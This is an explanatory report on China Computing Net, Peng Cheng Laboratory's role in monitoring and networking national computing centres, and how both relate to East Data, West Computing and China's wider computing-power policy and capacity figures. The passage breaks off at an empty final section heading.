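# China Computing Net and Peng Cheng Laboratory's role in networking national computing centres

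## What is the China Computing Net, and what does it mean to network computing centres?

China Computing Net (中国算力网, or C2NET) is a network and software platform that links computing centres across China, so that a user in one city can run work on machines in another. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen leads it and first showed it publicly in June 2022. The China Computer Federation, a professional society, defined C2NET in *中国算力网*, a 2026 entry in its magazine, as a new kind of infrastructure that joins computing resources at high speed and schedules tasks across them as one system. The aim is a single service, open to all of society, that draws on many kinds of chips in many places. The entry ends with the hope, repeated throughout the official literature, that people will be able to use computing as conveniently as electricity.

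Peng Cheng Laboratory is a state-backed research institute. In *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*, its director, Gao (2020), described its work as giving the AI community enough computing power, data and open-source models to train large systems. The laboratory also runs its own large AI machines. According to 睿思网's *鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026), the latest began trial operation in October 2026 and will become a core node of China Computing Net (C2NET).

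C2NET is easy to confuse with the "national integrated computing power network" (全国一体化算力网), or national computing network for short, which is a goal of state policy. China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for this network, and People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) describes it as infrastructure for scheduling and operating computing resources across the country, at large scale and high utilisation. C2NET contributes to that goal, and the laboratory houses a test platform that monitors capacity for the national computing network. Ministries, telecom companies and cities are building other parts on their own platforms.

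The names "China Computing NET" and "East Data, West Computing" were confused early on. East Data, West Computing is the programme launched in 2022 to steer data centres to eight hub regions, several of them in the west, where power is cheap. *Intelligence-Endogenous Management Platform for Computing and Network Convergence* (Hong, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which Gao Wen co-authored, puts the heading "China Computing NET" over a paragraph that mostly describes that programme. A figure for "the computing network" in a Chinese news report therefore needs checking before anyone attributes it to C2NET.

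### Centres, clusters and units

A computing centre is one site with servers under one operator. A cluster is a set of AI chips joined by a local network fast enough for all of them to work on one job. Clusters can be very large. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) covers the public debut of the Dawning 8000, a Chinese-made machine with 100,000 accelerator cards. Chinese documents also use "cluster" for the ten regional groupings of data centres under East Data, West Computing, and "data centre cluster" always means one of those groupings.

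Engineers rate such machines in floating-point operations per second, or FLOPS. One PFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second, and one EFLOPS is 10^18. An official Chinese glossary, *名词解释*, equates 1 EFLOPS with roughly 500,000 mainstream server processors or 2 million laptops. In June 2026 China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity, 177% more than a year earlier, according to 经济参考报's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026).

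That total counts operations on 16-bit numbers (FP16), which suit AI. Scientific computing usually needs 64-bit numbers, and an AI chip can do many more 16-bit operations per second than 64-bit ones. PFLOPS figures are therefore hard to compare without knowing their precision. The glossary does not give the precision behind its laptop figure, so it would be wrong to multiply the total by 2 million laptops.

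The official term for computing on AI chips is "intelligent computing". *算力网* (郭, 彭 and colleagues, 2024), a report on a China Computer Federation workshop, distinguishes it from general computing and supercomputing. General computing runs on ordinary processors (CPUs), mostly for cloud services, and has no special precision requirements. Supercomputing is used for scientific work such as drug design and the analysis of genomes and weather data, and needs 64-bit arithmetic. Intelligent computing uses graphics processors (GPUs) and related chips to train AI models and run them for users.

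Chips differ within each of these kinds too. A network is heterogeneous when it mixes chips from different makers or generations. Hong and colleagues list the resulting mismatches in hardware (instruction sets, clock speeds, cache sizes and bandwidth) and in software (computing platforms and programming interfaces).

Scheduling means deciding which centre runs which job and when, then sending it there. Zhang Huawei, who manages the scheduling product at the telecom company China Mobile, told People's Daily that the choice depends on the job's urgency, the budget and the type of chip required.

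### Monitored, dispatchable, pooled

In announcements about computing centres, "connected" to a computing network can mean any of three things, some much harder to achieve than others.

A centre is "monitored" if a platform receives reports of its capacity, which requires fairly little of the operator. The interface manual of a city platform in Xiamen, 厦门市算力调度服务平台 (2025), begins with the indicators that connected operators must submit each day. The biggest example is the test platform at Peng Cheng Laboratory. People's Daily reported that in June 2026 it covered 1.37 million PFLOPS of intelligent computing, about 72% of the national total. By late August the figure was 1.45 million PFLOPS, according to 东方财富网's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). That is at most about 66% of the national total, which was already 2,185 EFLOPS in June. The share fell, presumably because new centres were opening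 faster than the platform was adding them.

"Dispatchable" means that a platform can send the centre a whole job. 人民日报's *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026) describes an animation studio in the Greater Bay Area, the region around Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong, that sends its rendering work to the Gui'an data centre cluster in Guizhou, far inland. An operator that accepts such work takes on much more than a reporting duty. A notice from Shanghai's data and telecom authorities, 上海市数据局、上海市通信管理局's *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), invites suppliers to join the city's platforms and lists the two obligations separately. Suppliers must report the type and scale of their computing power, and they must give users stable service through the platform.

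"Pooled" means that chips in one centre share a single job with chips in another and must exchange intermediate results while it runs. The Dawning 8000's cards can do this inside one machine. For distant centres with different chips, the nearest example in the official documents is a research assignment. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) listed 22 technologies that it wanted to see advance by 2026, and its *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* invited companies and institutes to apply for subsidies to develop them. One item on the list (*算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*) is a system for orchestrating tasks over mixed chips at separate sites. Such a system might still only dispatch whole tasks to suitable sites rather than pool their chips.

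The term "pooling" (池化) can be confusing because Chinese computer scientists often use it in a looser sense. 郭 and colleagues use it to mean a shared system for naming and addressing computing resources, with one account for the whole network and one queue for everyone's tasks. Such a network would be very useful, but each job could still run entirely inside one centre.

Computing centres can be linked for monitoring without being scheduled as one system. 林 (2026), in *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测*, reported in September that MIIT's monitoring platform, which is separate from Peng Cheng Laboratory's, had linked up with the platforms of all 31 provincial-level regions, up from 10 a year before. The same article lists the rollout of integrated scheduling among the next steps. MIIT's interconnection plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, is similarly cautious. It follows the rule of connecting first and forming a network later,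 and says public computing resources should mostly have standardised connections by 2028.

The main news in the August announcement about the test platform was that 20-odd organisations that dispatch computing jobs had joined. The report by 东方财富网 gives the monitored capacity as 1.45 million PFLOPS, but not how much of it those organisations can send work to. It would be a mistake to treat the whole figure as dispatchable capacity, and a much bigger one to assume that all of it is working on one AI model.

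A centre can reach one degree of networking without reaching another because each has different obstacles. An operator can publish its numbers every day without accepting any outside jobs. It can also accept outside jobs but lack the software, or a fast enough link, for its chips to share one job with another centre's. Deng Qing, who directs work on the network's ecosystem at Peng Cheng Laboratory, told People's Daily that monitoring is a prerequisite for efficient scheduling. That is surely right, but monitoring is not enough on its own. In the same article, Zhang Huawei lists unsettled questions, including whether the network needs a single scheduling authority and how the participants should divide the proceeds.

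### How far the power-grid comparison holds

Drawing on the history of electricity, Gao Wen told 人民日报 that a computing network should let centres sell surplus computing power, as power stations sell surplus electricity over the grid. In the same article, Guo Mingjun, who heads the computing economy division of the State Information Center, a government research body, compared general, intelligent and supercomputing centres to hydro, coal and wind plants, and data networks to transmission lines.

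The argument that networking computing centres can reduce waste is sound. Demand in China is concentrated in the east, where building is expensive, while the west has space and power but fewer customers. Demand also varies by time of day and industry. If machines are idle in one province while users are waiting in another, connecting the two can help both.

The ambition is also much older than C2NET. The American computer scientist John McCarthy proposed computing as a public utility in 1961. *Computing Utility Needs Monadic Abstractions*, a 2026 position paper, finds that the goal has still not been fully reached, because differences in vendors, interfaces and software environments continue to divide the world's machines. An earlier attempt, "grid computing", took its name from the power grid. At the workshop that 郭 and colleagues report, Jin Hai, a professor at Huazhong University of Science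 and Technology, gave five reasons for its failure, three of which have more to do with money and management than with engineering. Grid computing had no effective business model and no market incentives. Its builders underestimated how hard it would be to manage many centres together and had unrealistic hopes for performance across sites. The system was also too complicated for users.

The comparison with a power grid does not hold for what the network carries. According to People's Daily, a computing network carries data and tasks to the places where the chips are, rather than carrying computing power itself. A kettle runs equally well on current from a dam in Guizhou or a power station in Guangdong, but a computing job has to reach a particular machine that is able to run it.

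A program written for one computing centre often can't run at another straight away. Users frequently have to recompile their programs for a different type of chip, as 郭 and colleagues note. Researchers in the United States and Europe have been working on common programming models for supercomputers, a much narrower field than a national network, and even there the same code does not perform equally well on different machines.

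The job also needs its software and data. Programs on shared machines usually run in containers, which package a program with everything it depends on. The system has to download and set up the container before the program can start. According to the workshop report, this commonly takes more than ten seconds, even for a program that then finishes in a few milliseconds. That delay is negligible in a training run that lasts weeks, but it is nearly the whole wait for a quick request. In conventional systems, users also have to put their data in place before they can send the task, a step that using electricity doesn't require.

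Computing centres also need a unit for billing. Generators and households use the kilowatt-hour for electricity. FLOPS is a rate, like the kilowatt, so it has to be multiplied by time to get a quantity that a centre can sell. 王 and 杨 (2026) report in *从一度电到“一度算力” 寻找智能时代的计量标尺* that Fang Lei, chairman of the AI cloud company 九章云极, has done this, and that the company charges customers by a unit of 312 TFLOPS (312 × 10^12 operations per second) for one hour. Nvidia's A100 chip has the same rated 16-bit speed, so the unit is close to an A100-hour. It is one company's billing unit, not a national standard. 郭 and colleagues mention a rival proposal from researchers, to count "basic operations", and say that computing networks urgently need some equivalent of the kilowatt-hour.

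A common unit is hard to agree on because the chips do different things well. *Computing Power Network* (2022), a survey of the field, sorts them into chips for logical, parallel and neural-network computing, and uses a mapping function to convert each group to a common scale before adding them up. The survey suggests that deep learning could help find the right measure. Without an agreed conversion, a national total is a sum of ratings, and two centres with equal ratings may take quite different times to do the same job. According to Hong and colleagues, this also makes it difficult to run a market in computing power, because buyers and sellers cannot easily judge its quality in a fair and transparent way.

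*国内外算力网与电力网、通信网建设及运营模式比较研究* (景, 张 and 李, September 2026) concludes that China cannot copy the model of the power grid or the telephone network in full, because computing resources can be stored, tasks can be moved in place and time, and standards have not converged. The point about standards fits everything above, and the study accordingly recommends a unified measure. The point about storage is doubtful, since an hour in which a chip sits idle is lost for good. But many tasks can wait, which gives a computing network an advantage over a power grid, whose operators have to match supply to demand from one second to the next. A film render or a long training run can queue until a machine somewhere is free, though remote surgery cannot.

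## What has Peng Cheng Laboratory built, and what is its role now?

Before Peng Cheng Laboratory linked other organisations' computing centres, it built a large one of its own around Cloud Brain II, a machine it developed with Huawei. The Shanghai news site Shine reported in *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI* that the first phase had a capacity of 100 PFLOPS and that the partners planned to reach 1,000 PFLOPS the following year. Huawei supplied its Atlas 900 cluster design, which combines its Ascend AI chips and Kunpeng processors. The laboratory planned to deploy four of these clusters, according to Shenzhen Government Online, the city government's website.

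Gao's slides on the larger machine include test results from June 2021. By then Cloud Brain II had 4,096 Ascend 910 chips, each rated at 256 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers. That makes about 1,049 PFLOPS in total, so the laboratory got the capacity it had planned.

To make so many chips work on one job, engineers raised the bandwidth of the data network from two 25-gigabit links to two 100-gigabit links. They also added 48 switches so that the connections between clusters could carry everything the servers sent, instead of only half. Cloud Brain II pools its chips on one site, and Gao gives its latency (the delay before data arrives) as 2 microseconds. On China Mobile's network in Hubei, People's Daily reports a delay of 10 milliseconds between Wuhan and the eight hubs, which is 5,000 times as long.

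The laboratory used Cloud Brain II to train Pangu, a Chinese language model with 200 billion parameters, and published the model with its code and training text. In MLPerf, a standard speed test, 1,024 of the machine's chips trained an image classifier in 0.65 minutes, compared with 0.58 minutes for the same number of Nvidia A100s.

An industry alliance organised OpenI, an open-source AI community for sharing software, data and models, which launched its platform at the laboratory. A companion site, iHub, hosted or mirrored more than 26,000 open-source projects. OpenI also let people outside the laboratory use Cloud Brain II. For one software competition, the laboratory set aside more than 80 PFLOPS, less than a tenth of the machine's capacity, to support over 5,000 contestants.

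Much of the community's early work was adapting existing models to MindSpore, Huawei's framework for building and training AI. Participants adapted more than 70 models in three organised rounds in 2021. According to Gao, these made up over 60% of the migrated models in MindSpore's public library. The work was useful, but it also shows how much the platform depended on volunteers and partners to fill gaps in the software for its chips.

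Gao also had a plan for sensitive data. City governments would deposit data with Cloud Brain II, and researchers would send programs to it without seeing the full data. Researchers would debug their programs on samples, then the programs would run on the real data in a sealed environment, and a reviewer would check the results before releasing them. The plan covers one trusted site, but a national network would face the same problem at many centres, because its customers would be sending programs and data to operators they don't know.

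### The 2022 launch

C2NET debuted in June 2022 at Huawei's conference for partners and developers. Shine's *Interconnected national AI computing network debuts* reported that it linked AI computing centres and supercomputing networks in nine cities, including Beijing, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Chengdu. Mei Jianping, vice director of the high-tech department at the Ministry of Science and Technology, presented it as a way to support the digital economy and independent innovation. A senior ministry official called it the prototype for a future national network.

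The article describes C2NET as based on Huawei's Ascend and Kunpeng chips. This made the first version easier to build than a network of mixed chips, because a program written for one Ascend centre is much more likely to run at another. The launch is therefore weak evidence about the harder problem of linking centres that bought from different suppliers.

It is less clear what users could do on the first day. According to Shine, the centres could share computing capabilities, and users, mainly research organisations and industrial firms, could complete their work directly in the network. This amounts to a claim that the network was dispatchable, at least for some users. But the same article lists unified task scheduling and a user-friendly interface among the features of the network that China was still building on the prototype. It gives no total capacity or number of jobs. It also doesn't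 describe any job that ran across two centres at once, so the word "share" is not evidence of pooling.

In August 2022 China Daily reported that another centre had connected to C2NET, and named Xi'an, Nanjing and Qingdao among the cities with linked centres. Feng Dan, a computer science professor at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, called the connection a big step forward for East Data, West Computing. The article does not explain whether the newly connected centre could accept jobs from other cities or only had a working link and an account on the platform.

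Trivium China's *Light speed as a service* (2022) reports that Gao Wen spoke at the China Computer Conference that December about some of the challenges of building the national computing network. Trivium, a firm that follows Chinese policy, described the laboratory as responsible for some of the key research and development behind the project. Later evidence mostly supports this description, which gives the laboratory a narrower role than running the network.

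A year later, in December 2023, more than 20 experts from universities and industry met at a China Computer Federation workshop. In their summary of the workshop, 郭 and colleagues list as still unsolved the question of how to gather computing capacity from all over the country and supply, manage and use it as one system. The experts considered connecting the centres only the first step. That step involves storage and data transmission as well as chips, so a centre with plenty of processors may still be poorly connected if users cannot get their data to it.

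C2NET's growth since then is hard to measure because officials changed what they counted. The 2022 reports give the number of cities, nine, and the number of centres. The 2026 announcements about the laboratory's platform give the computing power being monitored, 1.45 million PFLOPS, most of it in centres that other organisations run. They give no figures for C2NET's own centres, users or completed jobs, so comparing them with the 2022 reports doesn't show how much C2NET has grown.

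### The test platform

The laboratory's most visible national role is now hosting the test platform for monitoring and scheduling the national computing network. The platform covers all ten data centre clusters in the eight hubs, and some computing centres elsewhere. Staff in Shenzhen can see how much intelligent computing each region has. The data also goes to the National Data Administration, the government agency in charge of data policy. In a July 2026 speech, which the broker Webull published in machine translation, Gao said the laboratory supplies the agency with a real-time database that can show each centre's operating status.

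The table sorts the main claims about the laboratory's machines and networks by degree of connection.

| Date | Claim | Degree of connection |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Cloud Brain II has 4,096 AI chips (Gao) | Pooled, on one site |
| June 2022 | C2NET links centres in nine cities (Shine) | Dispatchable by description; no capacity given |
| August 2022 | A further centre has connected to C2NET (China Daily) | Unclear |
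| June 2026 | The test platform covers 1.37 million PFLOPS (People's Daily) | Monitored |
| August 2026 | The test platform covers 1.45 million PFLOPS, and 20-odd dispatching organisations have joined (东方财富网) | Monitored; dispatchable share not given |
| October 2026 | Cloud Brain III begins trial operation with 10,000 PFLOPS (睿思网) | One site; due to become a core C2NET node |

The platform's share of national capacity depends heavily on which national total is used. The 72% that People's Daily gave in June implies a total of 1.9 million PFLOPS. But Hu Jianbo, who directs the National Institute of Data Development, put the total at 2.4 million at the end of June, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The platform's June capacity is 57% of that total, and its August capacity is 60%.

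The most likely explanation for the 72% is that someone divided a recent monitoring figure by an older national total. The national total was 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), so on Hu's count China added about 810,000 PFLOPS in six months. A total of 1.9 million PFLOPS would fit some point in the spring. If an older total was used, the apparent fall in coverage from 72% in June to 66% in August may be largely due to the different totals, and the platform may never have covered as much as 72% of the computing power that existed at the time.

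The platform still has to grow quickly to maintain its share of national computing capacity. It added 80,000 PFLOPS between the June and August announcements. At the growth rate of the first half of the year, China as a whole would have added roughly 350,000 PFLOPS over the same weeks.

The August count of dispatching organisations is little help in estimating how much of the monitored capacity will accept outside jobs, because a telecom company with dozens of data centres and a small broker with none would each count as one organisation. The capacity open to outside jobs could be anywhere from a small fraction of the 1.45 million PFLOPS to most of it.

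### Gao's timetable

Gao's timetable suggests that it is nearer the small end, at least for jobs sent through the national system. China Daily's *Computing power highlighted as new-generation infrastructure in AI era* (2026) reports that he presented the timetable, which divides the work into three stages, on 18 July 2026 at a forum in Shanghai that the laboratory helped to organise.

The first stage is to gather computing resources. Gao said this was 70% complete because 70% of the country's computing resources were in the database, so this stage consists of monitoring. In the second stage, which Gao expected to take about five years, centres would compute together for particular groups of users, such as those inside certain companies, but the network would stay closed to the public. The network would open to everyone only in the third stage, once the second was working well and there were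 systems for billing and management. That might take ten or twenty years.

The wording of the second stage is ambiguous. "Collaborative computation", the phrase in Webull's translation, could mean that several centres share one job, which would be pooling. *高文院士详解中国算力网三阶段发展路径* (DoNews, 2026), a news brief on the same speech, describes the goal as intelligent scheduling of tasks, which sounds more like dispatching whole jobs to suitable centres. The brief can't settle the question because it is only a few lines long and was generated automatically, but dispatching is the less ambitious reading and fits a five-year schedule better.

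Both versions are hard to reconcile with the tone of the 2022 launch, when Shine compared using C2NET to using electricity. DoNews uses C2NET's Chinese name, 中国算力网, for the project in Gao's speech, and says it will be more than ten years before people can use computing like electricity. Both accounts can be true if C2NET in 2022 was a small working version for research organisations and firms, on one family of chips. Extending it to rival operators, mixed hardware and the general public is a much larger job. The officials and engineers in China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) likewise described the national grid as a decades-long effort.

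Gao's estimate that public access could be twenty years away deserves more weight than the slogans about electricity, because as the laboratory's director he has good reason to make the network sound nearly finished. To his credit, he gave this estimate to an audience of scientists, entrepreneurs and investors.

### What the laboratory controls

The laboratory owns very little of the computing capacity it monitors. Cloud Brain III's first 10,000 PFLOPS are about ten times the capacity of Cloud Brain II, but only 0.7% of what the test platform monitored in August, assuming both figures count 16-bit operations. Qingyang, a hub in Gansu where China Mobile runs a large data centre, had more than 110,000 PFLOPS at the end of 2025. The laboratory is still building Cloud Brain III while operating it, so its share may grow, but it would have to grow enormously for the laboratory to become a major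 supplier.

Cloud Brain has been a success as a research machine. It won first prize in the State Science and Technology Progress Award in July 2026, according to 南方网's *“鹏城云脑”获国家科技进步奖一等奖* (2026). The prize was for the laboratory's computer, so it isn't evidence of how well C2NET works.

Government bodies hold most of the powers that a national operator would need. The National Data Administration and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, are in charge of building the national computing network. The Administration announced the arrival of the dispatching organisations in August. It also plans to speed up the deployment of a full monitoring and scheduling platform, and the laboratory's version is the test for it. The laboratory may well supply much of the software or run the full platform under contract, but the Administration will decide that.

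Other bodies also set some of the standards. TC609, a national technical committee on data standardisation, has issued nine technical documents that set out most of the framework for computing networks. The laboratory can influence such rules through research and through trials on its test platform, where engineers can check whether a proposed interface works with real centres, but it can't make a rule binding by writing software for it.

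Hosting the platform also does not give the laboratory authority over anyone's machines. If its staff see idle chips in a China Mobile data centre, they still need China Mobile's agreement before a customer's job can run there. As long as the network has no single scheduling authority, the laboratory's influence depends on persuading operators that they would benefit from joining.

The laboratory's lack of authority may even help. Telecom companies and cloud providers compete for the same customers, so they have good reason to be wary of showing rivals which of their machines are idle. A research laboratory that sells little computing is a more acceptable host for that information. However, the laboratory is not fully neutral, because its longtime partner Huawei sells chips and has an interest in which software becomes standard.

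Yu Yue, a researcher at the laboratory, proposed in 2026 that the network operate as a market, with a trading platform, service guarantees and rules on trust. This is sensible for an organisation that cannot give orders, because operators have a reason to accept outside jobs if they can earn money from them. A trading platform would also let them advertise spare machines without handing control to a central scheduler. Zhang Huawei of China Mobile, which would be one of the largest sellers, also wants the network to use established market methods for matching buyers with sellers and finding prices.

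Service guarantees are harder to provide. If a customer's training run fails after two weeks at an unfamiliar centre, it may not be obvious who should pay, because the cause could be the centre's chips, the link that carried the data, the scheduling software or the customer's own program. Someone has to keep records that all sides accept, judge disputes and penalise centres that break their promises. The laboratory could build the record-keeping system, and contracts could set the penalties, but the value of a guarantee depends on the organisation backing it.

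The centre needs assurance that a stranger's program will not damage its systems, and customers need assurance that the centre will not copy their data or models. Gao's plan for Cloud Brain II addressed the risk of copying with sealed environments and a reviewer at a single site. In a national market, hundreds of operators would have to apply similar protections, and customers would need a way to check that they had.

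## How does the network fit into East Data, West Computing and the other state computing networks?

C2NET links machines that other organisations build. Since 2022 the government has strongly influenced where they build them, mainly through East Data, West Computing. In 2023 the Chinese news site Huanqiu reported that about 80% of the country's working data centres were in big cities and the crowded areas around them, mostly in the east. The programme steers many new data centres west, where land and power are cheap and the cooler climate reduces the energy needed to cool the machines.

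China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) puts the price of green electricity in Inner Mongolia at about 0.35 yuan ($0.05) per kilowatt-hour and reports that outside air can cool the machines for nearly ten months of the year. According to a 2022 Huanqiu article on Huawei's data centre networks, a data centre with more than 10,000 racks uses on the order of 100 million kilowatt-hours a year, so every 0.1 yuan off the price per kilowatt-hour saves its operator about 10 million yuan a year.

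The disadvantage is delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip to a machine 2,000 kilometres away takes at least 20 milliseconds. The Huanqiu article predicted that back-end processing, offline analysis and backups would move west first, because they don't need an immediate response. China Telecom described a similar division in a March 2022 account of its cloud business. Its sites in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou would store backups and do offline analysis for the whole country. Sites in the hubs around Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Chengdu would handle video and online shopping, and local sites in every province would serve self-driving cars and drones.

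AI has since created more work that suits data centres in the west. A training run can use chips in one building for weeks, so the distance to the user matters mainly when the data goes in and the finished model comes out. Chatbots can also run far from their users, since a reply usually takes seconds to generate and another 20 milliseconds is hard to notice. In October 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV reported that a new data centre in Qingyang, with more than 12,000 racks, would train large models and run them for users.

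### The policy documents of 2021 to 2023

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and three other central bodies first proposed the hubs for East Data, West Computing in May 2021. The NDRC, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, MIIT and the National Energy Administration formally launched the programme in February 2022. China Daily reported that they agreed to start building eight hubs and planned ten data centre clusters, which they said completed the overall layout of a national system of big-data centres. The announcement covered construction, and any network for sharing the machines would have to come later.

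The programme's eight hubs are Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area, Chengdu-Chongqing, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. The first three, around Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, are in the east, so a high share of national capacity in the hubs does not prove that computing has moved west.

In October 2023 MIIT and five other bodies issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which called for more than 300 EFLOPS of computing in total by 2025, with 35%, or about 105 EFLOPS, for intelligent computing. It also told builders to concentrate intelligent computing centres in the western hubs and in areas with an established AI industry. China had 1,590 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of 2025, but this figure is not directly comparable with the target because the plan does not state the arithmetic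 precision it used, and an AI chip's rating can be many times higher at 16-bit than at 32-bit precision.

The national computing network became a policy in its own right in December 2023, when the NDRC, the National Data Administration and three other bodies issued their opinions on "deeply implementing" East Data, West Computing and speeding up the network. Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) summarises them in English. China Daily's *每日一词|国家算力网 national computing power network* (2023) gives the targets for the end of 2025 more fully:

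- Hub regions should have more than 60% of all new computing capacity, and use it at a rate well above the national average.
- Delays should be 1 millisecond within a city, 5 milliseconds within a region and 20 milliseconds between hubs, at least in demonstration areas.
- New data centres in the hubs should get more than 80% of their electricity from green sources.
- Computing should be easier and cheaper to use, and sending data between hubs should cost much less.

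China very probably met the target for the hubs' share of new computing capacity. People's Daily reported that the hubs had more than 80% of national intelligent computing capacity at the end of March 2026. That figure covers old and new machines together, but it can be used to calculate a minimum share for the new ones. The national total was then 1,882 EFLOPS. China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026) reports that this was 2.5 times the level of a year earlier, so about 1,130 EFLOPS were new. The hubs had at least 1,505 EFLOPS. Even if all the older machines were in hubs, about 750 EFLOPS of the new capacity, or two-thirds, must have been there too. This calculation assumes that operators retired few machines, and it leaves out general computing and supercomputing, which the target included.

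The delay target looks less impressive because MIIT had already reported a one-way delay of under 20 milliseconds between hubs at the end of 2022, a year before the target existed. Yet in 2026 Huanqiu reported that China had "initially" brought the delay between the eight hubs down to 20 milliseconds, and that the best of them, Chengdu-Chongqing, could reach the other nodes in 12.4 milliseconds. Either the planners set a target that had already been met, or they meant a stricter measure, such as round-trip delay.

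Delays are low on some of the shorter routes. China Mobile's network in Hubei has delays of 1 millisecond within a city and 5 milliseconds across the province, and China Daily gives the delay from Inner Mongolia to Beijing as no more than 5 milliseconds. A few examples like these may be enough to meet the target, which only called for initial results in demonstration areas, but they are little evidence of what an ordinary customer's connection is like.

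Whether the new data centres met the green-power target is unclear. According to 经济参考报, China Telecom's general manager told the September 2026 computing conference that clean energy supplied 98% of the electricity at a computing centre in Zhangjiakou, north-west of Beijing. In Ningxia, a 500-megawatt solar plant began sending power directly to a data centre park in May 2026. The owner expects it to produce 970 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 110 megawatts, and wind power helps supply the park at night. Companies like to publicise sites such as these, so they are a poor guide to the average data centre.

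There is also little evidence on transmission costs. In June 2026 China Securities Journal reported an industry claim that a yearly rental charge, apparently for a fast private line between regions, had fallen from as much as a million yuan or more to between 200,000 and 300,000. If that reduction is typical, it would make distant centres practical for many more customers.

### Plans and markets in 2026

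The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 treats construction and sharing as parts of one project. In EUCLERA's English translation, it calls for advancing East Data, West Computing in order to build "a nationwide integrated computing network". This includes a platform for monitoring and scheduling, and standards for connecting, pooling and running computing resources. Another chapter provides for faster development of the hubs, and for moderate expansion in other suitable regions to serve users who need quick responses. The plan also says the government will study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" clusters for AI, so the government evidently did not expect a network of scattered centres to meet every need.

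The passages on the network give no capacity target, which may be a deliberate change of emphasis. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China argued in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that local governments had raced to build data centres to meet earlier numerical targets, often without regard for the local power supply or demand. She reads the plan's call for "orderly" construction as Beijing taking back authority over where capacity gets built. She also links the plan's focus on efficiency to American export controls, which limit the advanced chips China can buy and so give it more reason to make good use of the ones it has.

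The Five-Year Plan already included the computing network when it came out in March 2026. The network then joined the "six networks", a list of infrastructure priorities that came from a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, on 28 April. Xinhua's report of the meeting names water, a new type of power grid, computing, next-generation communications, underground city pipes and logistics. The list appears in a passage on raising domestic demand, just before a call to start major projects whose preparations are complete. The leadership therefore wanted the network partly to stimulate the economy, and investment helps with that even before anyone uses the machines.

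In early June the NDRC promised planning and implementation guidelines for all six networks. According to gov.cn's *A 1-Minute Guide to China's "Six Networks"* (2026), these would set investment priorities and divide the targets into annual tasks. On 18 June Li Chao, a spokesperson for the NDRC, said market forces would play the decisive role in developing the network, while the commission would coordinate the work and provide guidance.

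The two statements are compatible if the government chooses the regions and the rules while companies decide what to build and whom to serve. The market is still unusual because the state owns both China Mobile, which runs a large data centre in Qingyang, and the Bank of China. The bank announced in September that it and its partners would provide at least 300 billion yuan to companies in the computing industry over the plan period and support at least 100 major intelligent computing projects.

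Private companies also face a shortage of GPUs that neither the planners nor the market can quickly end. Cheap land in Gansu is of little use to a company until it has chips to put there. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, below its own target. The company's president blamed the supply of GPUs and said that for long periods Tencent had been unable to buy them.

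### What China has built, and where

Official totals show how quickly intelligent computing capacity has grown. The first figure in the table is from Zhu (2025), *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*.

| Date | National intelligent computing capacity |
|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 788 EFLOPS (Zhu) |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS (CCPIT) |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 EFLOPS (China Daily) |
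| End of June 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS (经济参考报) |

These totals show that capacity has nearly tripled in a year, but they come from different agencies, so they are a poor basis for conclusions about a single quarter. On these figures, China added about 800 EFLOPS in the second half of 2025 and about 600 in the first half of 2026, which would mean that construction had slowed, but there was no slowdown if Hu Jianbo's higher total for June is used.

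Most of the growth seems to have come from putting more powerful machines in each rack. Zhu reports nearly 10.9 million standard racks in use in June 2025, and China Daily reports 14.45 million at the end of March 2026. The number of racks grew by about a third in that period, while intelligent computing capacity more than doubled. Denser racks need more electricity in the same space, which helps explain why officials now talk so much about power. According to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026), China's computing centres used nearly twice as much electricity in 2025 as the Three Gorges hydropower project generates in a year.

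Qingyang, a small inland city in Gansu, probably owes most of its computing capacity to East Data, West Computing. It had no large server halls when it received hub status in 2021, but by the end of 2025 it had more than 110,000 PFLOPS, about 7% of the national total. Developers planned 22 more data centre buildings there for 2026, and People's Daily reported that capacity should pass 200,000 PFLOPS by the end of that year.

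Inner Mongolia has also attracted private investment. By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had a presence there, and their combined investment exceeded 200 billion yuan, according to China Daily. The region's low costs help, as does its closeness to Beijing, which lets operators sell to customers who would not accept the network delay from Gansu or Guizhou.

Construction near the big cities has also continued. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) reports that Langfang, an hour's drive from Beijing, has 36 data centres. They serve companies such as Huawei and JD.com and handle work that needs an immediate response. CCTV reported that an undersea data centre off Shanghai, powered directly by wind turbines, had begun commercial operation. Langfang and Shanghai are both in eastern hubs, so this capacity counts towards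 the 80%.

Alongside the eight hubs and ten data centre clusters, officials have added three regions for coordinating computing with electricity. Some cities are also making their own plans outside the hubs. Chongqing's June 2026 plan includes a joint computing base in Xinjiang, which is not a hub, with clusters of at least 10,000 cards. Chongqing companies would take part on market terms, and the city could use Xinjiang's electricity without transmitting it to Chongqing.

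### Why building in the west does not amount to a network

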